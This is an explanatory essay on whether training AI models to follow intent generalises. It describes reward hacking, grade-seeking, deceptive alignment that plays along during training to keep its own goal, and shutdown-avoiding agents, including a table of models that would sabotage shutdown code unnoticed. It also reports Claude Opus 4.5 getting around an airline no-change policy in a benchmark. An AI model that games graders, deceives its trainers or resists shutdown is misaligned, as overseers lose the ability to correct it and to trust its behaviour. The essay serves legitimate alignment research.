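# Whether training AI systems to follow intent carries over to new environments

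## What training for intent means

Training for intent is a group of methods for making an AI model do what the people instructing it mean. The alternative is to give the model one objective to pursue regardless of what those people later ask. Companies that build language models now rely on training for intent, but they can train a model on only a limited set of tasks, and their customers use it for many others. It is an open question whether a disposition the model learns on the training tasks carries over to the others.

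Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, such as a booking site) for a cheap flight to London, in time for a conference on 15 March. A designer might give the agent a fixed objective, which stays the same whatever the operator asks or later wants. Here, the objective is to minimise the price of a ticket that reaches London by that date. While the agent is searching, the organisers move the conference to Paris. The fixed-objective agent still buys the London ticket, because its objective doesn't refer to the conference. If the traveller writes to cancel the trip, this agent treats the message only as a possible obstacle to the purchase. An intent-following agent treats the original request as evidence of what the traveller wants. It looks at fares to Paris or asks the traveller what to do, and it stops if the traveller cancels. The designer could add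 clauses about venues and cancellations to the fixed objective, but the agent would still fail when a change occurred that nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for the second kind of agent. The model should weigh the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It should drop an instruction once a later message of equal authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. It may not adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and gives permission to book everything. The recommended reply restates the dates and hotel area, proposes a $4,000 ceiling and a 24-hour limit, and asks for confirmation before spending anything. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release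 Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The usual definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano called this intent alignment, a useful name because other writers use "alignment" more broadly. The definition concerns motive. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Better knowledge would make the assistant better at the work, but not more aligned.

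Christiano intends "trying to do what H wants" to be read *de dicto* ("of what is said") rather than *de re* ("of the thing"). Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples for H, believing that H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because its aim is to do whatever H wants, even though it is wrong about the fruit. Christiano therefore counts A as aligned. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the specific thing H wants, which is oranges, and A is not trying to buy oranges. An agent with the *de dicto* aim also has a reason to ask questions. It should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the interruption would be.

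The reverse case matters more for generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs and in environments it did not train on. An agent might have a fixed goal of buying oranges and work for a person, H, who happens to like them. It satisfies the *de re* reading and fails the *de dicto* one. While H wants oranges, nobody can distinguish it from an agent that is trying to please H. Their behaviour differs only when H's tastes change. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a model in a new environment competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A record of good behaviour can be consistent with several such rival goals.

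Unlike Christiano, OpenAI counts misunderstanding as a form of misalignment. It lists misunderstanding under "misaligned goals" and gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". On Christiano's definition, that assistant may be perfectly aligned but bad at the job. It is therefore worth checking whether a developer's report of misalignment concerns what the model was trying to do or only what it got wrong.

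Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Inferring a machine's motive from its training objective seems to be a mistake, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally try to maximise their number of descendants. He finds the other half of the definition, "what H wants", even more problematic.

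*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should think and act, breaks the second half into parts. It starts with the model's principals, the people or organizations whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. A principal has immediate desires, which the model should read neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a new argument. A principal also has final goals behind the request, such as a program that works as a whole, and background standards they would never think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same programming language.

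Neither company trains for intent alone. Askell and Carlsmith rank safety and ethics above helpfulness, and OpenAI sets some rules that no user or developer can override. A deployed model's refusal may therefore result from a rule that its developer put first rather than from a failure to follow intent.

### How developers train for it

After pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, it continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such base models do not follow instructions. Developers first address this with instruction tuning. They collect pairs of instructions and good responses across many tasks, such as translation and arithmetic, and adjust the model's parameters to make such responses more probable. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) summarises the results as strong performance on tasks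 absent from the training data, sometimes matching or exceeding that of larger models without the tuning. Some of the training clearly carries over to new tasks, but these results measure only the ability to read a new instruction and carry it out.

Learning from human feedback usually follows, a method associated with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People rank responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict human judgments. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable, within limits that protect the model's language ability. A variant called direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model's parameters directly from the rankings.

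An AI can also supply some of the feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles, which spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing material. Other developers train models more directly on a written specification. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment, which starts from the idea that reasoning models give safer answers when the relevant policies are in the prompt. Putting every policy into every prompt makes the prompts very long, so developers train the model to identify the policies that apply and reason over them without having them in the prompt.

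All of these methods grade the model with something simpler than the operator's intent. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) gives the general form for reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected value of

R(y, I)

where I stands for the instructions in a prompt, y for the model's response, and R for a reward function that is either a program or a reward model. The average runs over prompts from a training distribution. The reward is simply the number that R returns. Because I appears inside the function, the response that earns a high reward changes with the request, so a fixed grader does not by itself teach a fixed objective. What stays fixed is the way of judging. A program can verify that an answer has fewer than 200 words, but it has no access to the reason the user wanted a short one. Developers may retrain a reward model between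 rounds, and even then each update pushes towards whatever the current grader scores highly.

R is thus a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

### Training environments and their graders

A training environment is a set of tasks together with the inputs, tools and grading under which a model trains. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a typical one. The model attempts each task 16 times, calling software tools inside a sealed container. A language model grades each final response against a rubric that human experts wrote for that task, and the scores determine the model's next update. The developers wanted to know whether the gains would transfer to outside benchmarks the model had never trained on, that is, whether it had learned general skills or tricks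 specific to one environment.

Training may carry over to similar tasks but not to very different ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five environments, including a simulated web shop and text-based household chores, and splits the tasks in each into easy and hard. A model trained on easy shopping tasks might succeed at hard ones and still fail at the chores. Both studies measure success at tasks. A higher score in a new environment is good evidence of competence but weak evidence of motive, because a capable agent with some other goal could also earn it.

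Graders often make mistakes even on the tasks they were built to grade. τ-bench is a test in which an agent handles customer requests, such as changing a flight, by talking to a simulated passenger and operating a booking system. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. A developer who trained a model on those tasks would sometimes reward it for matching answers that no passenger or airline wanted.

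### What might carry over

The claim that intent-following generalises can mean that a model still understands what users want in a new environment, that it still acts on that understanding, or that it does so even when something else is rewarded more. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who asks the model to "edit my code so the tests don't fail". The model may understand that this user wants working code and that the tests are only a check on it. If it is also disposed to act on that understanding and finds no general fix, it tells the user so, as Askell and Carlsmith want, and does not write code that merely recognises the test cases and forces them to pass. The understanding could carry over to a new environment without the disposition. The disposition could also carry over but give way when a shortcut is rewarded more, for instance in a training run whose grader counts only passed tests.

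The dispute is mostly about whether the disposition to follow intent holds when something else is rewarded more. Capable models can still misread a request, but evidence of good comprehension does little to settle the dispute, because a model with a different goal would need to understand its instructions just as well to score highly in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises the concern that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. OpenAI adds that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

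Telling these apart in practice is hard. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 report on that model, describes an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model played an airline agent under a policy that forbade changes to basic economy bookings. Simulated passengers asked for changes anyway, one of them after a death in the family, and the model found ways around the rule. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. Sometimes it moved the passenger up to a cabin class whose tickets allow changes and then changed the flight. The model lost marks because the rubric required a refusal. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to state that it aimed to block every path to a modification.

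That result has two possible explanations. The model may not have understood the policy's purpose until someone spelled it out, which would be a failure of understanding. Or it may have understood the purpose but given the passenger's wishes more weight until the wording ruled that out, which would be a matter of disposition. The passenger and the airline also wanted different things, so "following intent" was ambiguous until someone decided whose intent came first. The score is hard to interpret too. The model got about 70% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version in which Anthropic had corrected the loopholes, but that version also corrected other faults in set-up and grading.

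Many predictions about what a model will do under pressure assume that it is a utility maximiser, an agent whose choices maximise the expected value of one function that scores outcomes. If the flight-booking agent were a utility maximiser whose function counted only cheap tickets to London, being switched off in mid-search would lower its expected score, so it would have a reason to prevent that. It is disputed whether a model trained to follow intent fits this description.

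Corrigibility is the disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Askell and Carlsmith use the word in a less demanding sense. Their corrigible model may object openly and may decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it does not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to stop its legitimate principals from pausing or retraining it. They want this to hold even if the model rejects their reasons for it, and even if its other values turn out worse than they intended. It is meant as a safeguard in case the rest of the training fails to carry over. But this corrigibility also comes from training, so it can serve as a safeguard only in environments where it carries over.

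## Why varied tasks might teach a model to follow intent

The main argument that a disposition to follow intent will carry over starts from the variety of the training tasks. A model that only ever booked cheap flights could do well with that as its fixed objective. A model that also translates letters and repairs programs has to find out each time what to do, and the request is the obvious place to look. With "policy" meaning the rule by which a model turns an input into a response, the argument runs:

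1. The training tasks have different goals, but all of them reward the model for doing what the request asked.
2. The simplest policy that does well on all of them reads the goal from the request and pursues it.
3. Training favours simple policies over complicated ones that do equally well.
4. Training therefore produces a policy that reads goals from requests, and the policy will do the same in environments it has never met.

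Inferring the goal from a request may be easy for a model. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) points out that a model can learn through prediction what people tend to mean, so its designers only have to make it act on that understanding, without also teaching it human values.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 holds only where the grader is right, because the tasks strictly have in common only that a high grade counts as success. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the incorrect tests and scores well with the reward model. Training pushes against obedience wherever disobeying an instruction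 gets more reward.

Developers can respond by improving the grader. They can also rewrite the training instructions to ask for what the grader rewards, a technique called inoculation prompting. For instance, if the grader only counts passed tests, developers might write in the prompt that code written just to pass the tests is fine for this exercise. The model can then take the shortcut without disobeying its instructions.

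Training might teach a model to read the goal from the request (premise 2), or it might teach a collection of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. A kludge can earn the maximum reward if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because one motive per grader is then enough. Ten thousand tasks under two graders may therefore offer little of the variety that the argument needs. However, a kludge has no motive suited to an unfamiliar task, so each new training environment strengthens whichever general motive already produces good responses there. Language models learn general patterns of text more than they memorise passages for much the same reason. This is a good argument for a general motive, but following intent is only one of the candidates.

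Decent evidence supports premise 3, that training favours simple policies. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even when nobody penalises complexity. But a policy that sounds simple in English may not be simple for a network. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network sorts by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data equally well. Similarly, "do what the user meant" is a short phrase, but nobody knows how much of a network is needed to represent it.

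Training might also never reach the simplest policy. Hubinger describes two views of training. In the first, runs on the same data produce similar models, as when a network trained on arithmetic eventually learns the exact algorithm. In the second, the result depends on the path training takes, as when several copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on identical data, generalised very differently. He considered both views plausible and leaned slightly towards the first. Mallen and Shlegeris add that path dependence can help, since many models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain reward hacks simply because they never tried them.

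Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion that intent-following carries over to new environments depends on the policy interpreting requests as its designers would. In training, the same response usually satisfies the user's words, the user's intention and the grader's criterion, so a policy that tracked any one of them would do well.

### Rival dispositions

One alternative to following intent is pursuing high grades, where the model treats the request as evidence about what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which an OpenAI model from late in a training run was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4.

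A model might instead follow the literal words of the request. Such a model also gets its goal from the request, so it satisfies premise 2 as stated, and its behavior fits any training set in which people say exactly what they mean.

A model might also comply to avoid being replaced. In 2020, Richard Ngo gave the example of an agent that obeys because disobedience would get it shut down. This agent would comply with every request for as long as it expected disobedience to lead to shutdown, but it would have no reason to obey an order to shut itself down if it could safely ignore the order. Training could produce such a motive unintentionally. One hypothesis in AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* is that a model acquires goals such as power or resources, which help achieve many other goals and so correlate with reward during training.

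Finally, the model may be imitating a helpful character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) compares a language model to an actor or author who can produce a vast range of characters, including the assistant. If so, the model should do whatever that character would do in a new environment. This reason to expect transfer doesn't depend on simplicity, because the model learned about helpful people from ordinary text before being trained on tasks. It also means that the model can follow its own idea of a helpful person over what a particular user wants.

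Suppose a developer trains a model on three tasks. The first is to translate a letter to a landlord that gives a moving date of 31 June, which doesn't exist. The second is to make a program pass its tests, one of which is wrong. The third is to book the cheapest flight to London, which has a 20-hour stopover. A reward model grades the translation, a program counts the passed tests, and another program compares the booking with an answer key. An intent-following model translates the letter and points out the date, fixes the program and reports the bad test, and asks the traveller about the stopover. The table shows how models with the other dispositions might behave differently. A model that is avoiding replacement would handle these three requests as the intent-following model does, so its row uses different ones.

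| Disposition | Translation | Coding | Booking | Does training contain the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a high grade | Leaves out the warning if the reward model prefers a clean translation | Writes code that recognises the bad test and passes it | Books whatever it expects the answer key to contain | Yes, but the grade favours the wrong response |
| Following the literal words | Translates the impossible date without comment | Deletes the bad test | Books the 20-hour stopover | Often, and a careful grader marks the response down |
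| Avoiding replacement | Mistranslates a memo about replacing the model, if nobody will notice | Sabotages code for shutting the model down, if nobody will notice | Botches a trip for the engineers who would retrain it, if nobody will notice | No; developers can only stage such a case, and the model may realise that |
| Imitating a helpful character | Softens an angry letter that the user wanted angry | Tidies code that the user wanted left alone | Adds a hotel that nobody asked for | Sometimes, though raters may like the extras |

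More training of the same kind can reduce literal-mindedness if developers add tasks where the wording and the intention differ, and if the grader can tell which one the model followed. It cannot remove grade-seeking, because a competent grade-seeker scores at least as well as an intent-follower on every graded task. At most, it can penalise the extra thinking that grade-seeking requires. It also cannot correct a model that is trying to avoid replacement, as long as that model believes someone is checking.

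### Storing the objective, pointing to it, or using it

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed terms for such differences. They studied trained models that search internally for the actions that score best on some objective, and compared the model's own objective with the one used to train it. They argued that after extensive training on diverse tasks, the model must somehow contain the training objective, and that it might do so in three ways.

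An *internally aligned* model has the training objective as its own, because training has adjusted the model's objective until the two match. A *corrigibly aligned* model has an objective that refers to what it has learned about the training objective, much as an instruction to obey the law refers to the law without listing it. A *deceptively aligned* model also knows the training objective but has a different one of its own, and it uses what it knows to score well so that training won't change its own objective.

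Hubinger illustrates these with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell. Luther would change his conduct if the text turned out to say something different, and Pascal would change his if he stopped believing in hell.

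Ngo's obedient agent resembles Pascal. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of the same reasoning. An agent on a three-by-three grid wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent will run five times, and if it moves towards B during either of the first two runs, training replaces its objective with "reach A". Going straight to B would therefore get it there only once, whereas going to A in the first two runs lets it keep its objective and reach B in the other three. This strategy makes sense only if the agent's objective extends past the next update, the agent knows what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

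The 2019 scheme uses "corrigible" in an unusual sense. A corrigibly aligned model is corrigible with respect to the training objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions". A model whose goal was to meet its grader's criterion, mistakes included, would count as corrigibly aligned without following intent.

### Why variety favours a pointer

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy calculation to explain why varied environments favour models that work out what to do at the time. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend a total effort P. The model itself spends effort x on whichever situation it faces, and building a model capable of that costs training f(x). They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The effort that goes into each situation is then

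(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is the preparation done in training, which is divided among all N situations. The second is the model's own work, all of which goes into the current situation. As N grows, the first term shrinks, so training does better by producing a model with a large x.

That calculation is about planning, but similar reasoning applies to goals. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole objective, whereas a pointing model can get part of it from its surroundings. As a rough illustration, suppose n tasks have unrelated goals, each taking k bits to describe. Storing them all takes nk bits. Suppose a pointer to the request takes c bits, not counting the ability to understand requests, which the model needs anyway. The pointer is then shorter once n exceeds c/k. Thousands of tasks should be enough, unless c is very large.

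A pointing model also takes more time, because it has to find out what the objective is before it can pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure for fast computation to favour stored objectives. Pressure for simplicity favours pointing instead, and they do not say which pressure is stronger.

Hubinger later described how the pointer might form. Early in training, the model picks up crude proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins in a coin-collecting game. Improving these proxies soon adds little reward, while learning about the world continues to increase it. Eventually the model's general knowledge includes a better account of what training rewards than the proxies provide. Training can then increase reward by disconnecting the proxies and using that knowledge to steer the model's actions.

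In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk doubted that this unused knowledge would build up. He argued that a model would develop a detailed account of the objective mainly because it was already using that account to choose actions, so its goals and its knowledge would improve together. Kirk thought this made a pointer more likely, and that the pointer might form before the model was capable of long-range deception.

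### Why it may be the wrong pointer

In the rough calculation above, the size of a pointer does not depend on the number of tasks. This gives a pointer an advantage over a long list of stored goals, and the advantage grows as tasks are added. But it applies equally to a pointer to the user's intention and a pointer to the grade, so adding tasks does not favor either one. Which one the network learns depends on which is easier for it to represent and on what the grader does when the two disagree.

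Hubinger lists several pointers that a model could confuse with the right one. It might learn to do whatever this computer encodes, whatever this human says, whatever the human in that chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. He compares this to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. This rule is simple and usually works, but a duckling raised by humans will follow a human. A model's mistake of this kind lowers its reward if the environment includes a case that exposes it. Hubinger assumes that developers will build environments difficult enough to include these cases, but he still expects the corrections to be slow, because each one fixes a rarer error than the last. Agents trained on a game where the coin was always at the right end of the level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because no training level put the coin anywhere else.

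Someone in the audience asked whether the reward signal might be the easiest thing for a model to point to. Hubinger thought not, because reward is awkward to describe in terms of what the model encounters and could mean several things, such as the output of a formula or the state of some transistors. He expected the simplest pointer to refer to something like humans, which are directly part of the model's world. This is probably the best simplicity argument for intent-following, but it looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because the grader is a familiar part of some models' world too. Højmark and colleagues report that training checkpoints of several leading models (copies saved partway through training) reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without special prompting.

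Simplicity may not count against deception either. Hubinger and colleagues give deceptively and corrigibly aligned models the same advantage in description length, because both can get the training objective from their surroundings. Hubinger also called the change to a deceptive model short and simple, because training only has to turn existing proxies into long-term goals. Kirk disagreed, arguing that a deceptive model needs a full account of the training objective and a pointer to it to score well. An honest model could use the same pointer as its goal, so in Kirk's view the deceptive model's description is no shorter, and it also has to be able to plan over the long term.

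Kirk's point seems right, but it only removes the supposed saving and doesn't make deception impossible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) still treats learned deception as a risk for future systems trained like today's. Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments eventually produces deceptive alignment if developers keep scaling it up, though he gave the figure off the top of his head and asked readers not to take it too seriously.

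### Which motives training selects for

More recently, Mallen and Shlegeris compared motives by how well each would survive training. In their account, a motive gains influence over a model to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. They then adjust for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, such as its simplicity. They liken this to Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior probability with new evidence to determine how likely a hypothesis is.

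They find three kinds of motive that would do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to keeping their influence over the model. Schemers want something later, such as long-term power, and need to get through training to reach it. Kludges are the patchworks described above. Following the developers' intent would do as well as these only if the grader were good enough that obedience always earned the most reward.

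The other considerations favour different motives. Fitness-seeking and scheming each apply one goal everywhere, which may take fewer parameters than a patchwork. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness, which favours schemers. But schemers have to reason from a distant goal back to the task, so pressure for speed counts against them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose the mechanism for deciding when to stop, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. Intent-following could start with an advantage because developers describe it to the model at length in their specifications. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect training to stop well short of the best possible score, so a motive that earns slightly less than the maximum can survive.

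*Physics of RL* (2026) questions the argument from varied tasks more directly. It presents a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning in which each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not. The AI being trained improves at both approaches with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the alternative, it takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, variety produces the grade-seeker. The rarer such reasoning is at first, the higher the threshold, and the relationship is roughly linear on log-log axes.

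The toy model's result depends heavily on the alternative to reward-seeking, which in the model is mostly a collection of local skills, each suited to its own environment. A general habit of working out what the user wants would also transfer widely, and if it transferred better than reasoning about reward, one of the model's main assumptions would fail. The post warns against taking the details seriously, because the model treats skill with reward-seeking and skill without it as entirely separate. The result is best read as showing that varied training favours whatever generalises most easily.

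Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested which way a real model leans. They fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If f is the style, their measure is

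gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the authority does not) − (rate of f when these preferences are reversed)

A model that ignored both preferences would score about zero, and one that sided with the authority would score below zero. The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

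The measure also gave the expected results on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of another model to flatter the user, the grader and the company's leadership respectively, and each time the gap on short Python tasks favoured the party that the copy was trained to flatter. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the pointer to the grade relative to the pointer to the user. They are weaker evidence about released models, which go through safety training that these checkpoints had not had. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) similarly describes current misalignment in general as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

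This reasoning leaves out some processes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes that reflection, in which a model thinks about its own motives and revises them, might matter more than anything that happens in training. Models that share memories or communicate with one another could also change their motives after release, much as culture changes what people care about.

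Developers choose which trained models to release, which adds a further round of selection. For example, they can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An intent-follower refuses, but so does a model that mainly wants to be deployed, because accepting would reveal that it isn't an intent-follower. Redwood Research therefore warns that developers who keep training until no model accepts the offer may end up with one that seeks deployment, or with a reward-seeker that has learned not to believe such offers.

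## What a finite set of environments can settle about a model's goal

The behaviour that developers reward in a finite set of environments may fit more than one goal. The standard example is CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

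CoinRun isolates one part of the intent-following problem, which is what a model learns when two goals require the same actions throughout training. The game doesn't test intent-following itself, because its agents receive no instructions. Language model training is similarly ambiguous if the literal words of the requests always match what the users wanted.

### Working out which goal the agent learned

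An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so its score is hard to interpret. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a replication with 100,000 training levels, in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at dodging lava and monsters. It kept moving right when it passed the coin.

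The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, because the coin had always been beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the system that chooses moves had learned different proxies in the same training run, so a developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

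Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is right. Researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished between those goals.

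Agents can also learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

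In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. But in a maze where agents searched for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge the area containing the cheese considerably before agents stopped using its location as a proxy. So the amount of variety needed differs between environments, and the variety also has to be of the right kind. The original CoinRun levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end.

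Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it had some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. In a small gridworld, one agent headed for the goal's old position, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it had a goal. Another got stuck when its starting point moved, and the probability for that agent was 0.0674. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers have to judge goal-directedness in language models less formally.

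### Ambiguous training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of what went wrong in CoinRun. Let U be the goal that training rewards and V some other goal. A training environment is *ambiguous* between U and V if the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions that training covers. The two goals *diverge substantially* if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly by U.

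They prove that if training is ambiguous between two such goals, U and V, and may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return one that misgeneralises. The proof considers an agent that is optimal for V everywhere. Because the training environment is ambiguous, the agent's policies are also optimal for U there, so training may return this agent. Where the goals diverge, it competently pursues V and performs very badly on U.

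The theorem shows what is possible but not how likely it is. It also assumes that training does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well. The conclusion would not apply to a method that reliably favoured U over V whenever both fitted the rewards, and people who hope that simplicity favours intent-following are hoping for such a method. But developers can't confirm that a method does this from the rewards alone, however many they collect.

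Accurate grading doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every label in training is right, but the engineer would miss subtler bugs elsewhere. A model that says whether the code is correct and a model that says what the engineer would conclude then receive identical rewards in training, but give different answers on the subtle bugs. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the model can learn, every model that performs optimally in training reproduces those mistakes. The same reasoning applies to the choice between doing what the user wants and doing what the grader will approve.

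### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to estimate how likely a bad outcome is when an agent in a new situation can either shut down or keep running. They assume the agent has learned a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of its environment and may differ from the function used in training.

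The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

Next, they put the agent in a state that it never visited in training and from which it can't reach any state it did visit. Training never tested the rewards of this state or the states reachable from it, so swapping the rewards of any two of them in a reward function keeps that function in the set.

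The argument then compares the shutdown state with *recurrent* states, which the agent can return to again and again. It collects the reward for shutdown only once. For a recurrent state it collects the reward on every visit, although later visits count for less because the agent discounts the future. Let W be the expected number of visits after discounting, which grows without limit as the discounting gets weaker. Shutting down can be the best choice only if

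r(shutdown) ≥ W × r(recurrent)

where r is the reward for a state. Suppose W is 4, the shutdown state is worth 10 and the recurrent state is worth 2. Shutting down gives 10 and staying gives 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards change places, shutting down gives 2 and staying gives 40. The same reversal happens whenever W is greater than 1, because the larger reward now belongs to the state that pays repeatedly.

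Now suppose there are n recurrent states for which W is greater than 1. Each reward function that favours shutdown has n different swapped versions, one for each of these states. All of them avoid shutdown, all of them fit the training record, and no two functions that favour shutdown share a swapped version. Functions that avoid shutdown therefore outnumber the others by at least n to 1 and make up at least

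n / (n + 1)

of the total. With n = 9, at least nine in every ten training-compatible functions avoid shutdown. If training picks one at random, with equal chances, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the equal chances among their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all and discounts the future only weakly, that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones. They invite other researchers to relax these assumptions and study how likely they are to hold.

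### What survives Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Most people would walk away because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases, and adding more options would hardly change that. If all training-compatible goals were equally likely, an artificial agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, and that chance would fall as more options were added. Thorstad argues that current models instead learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

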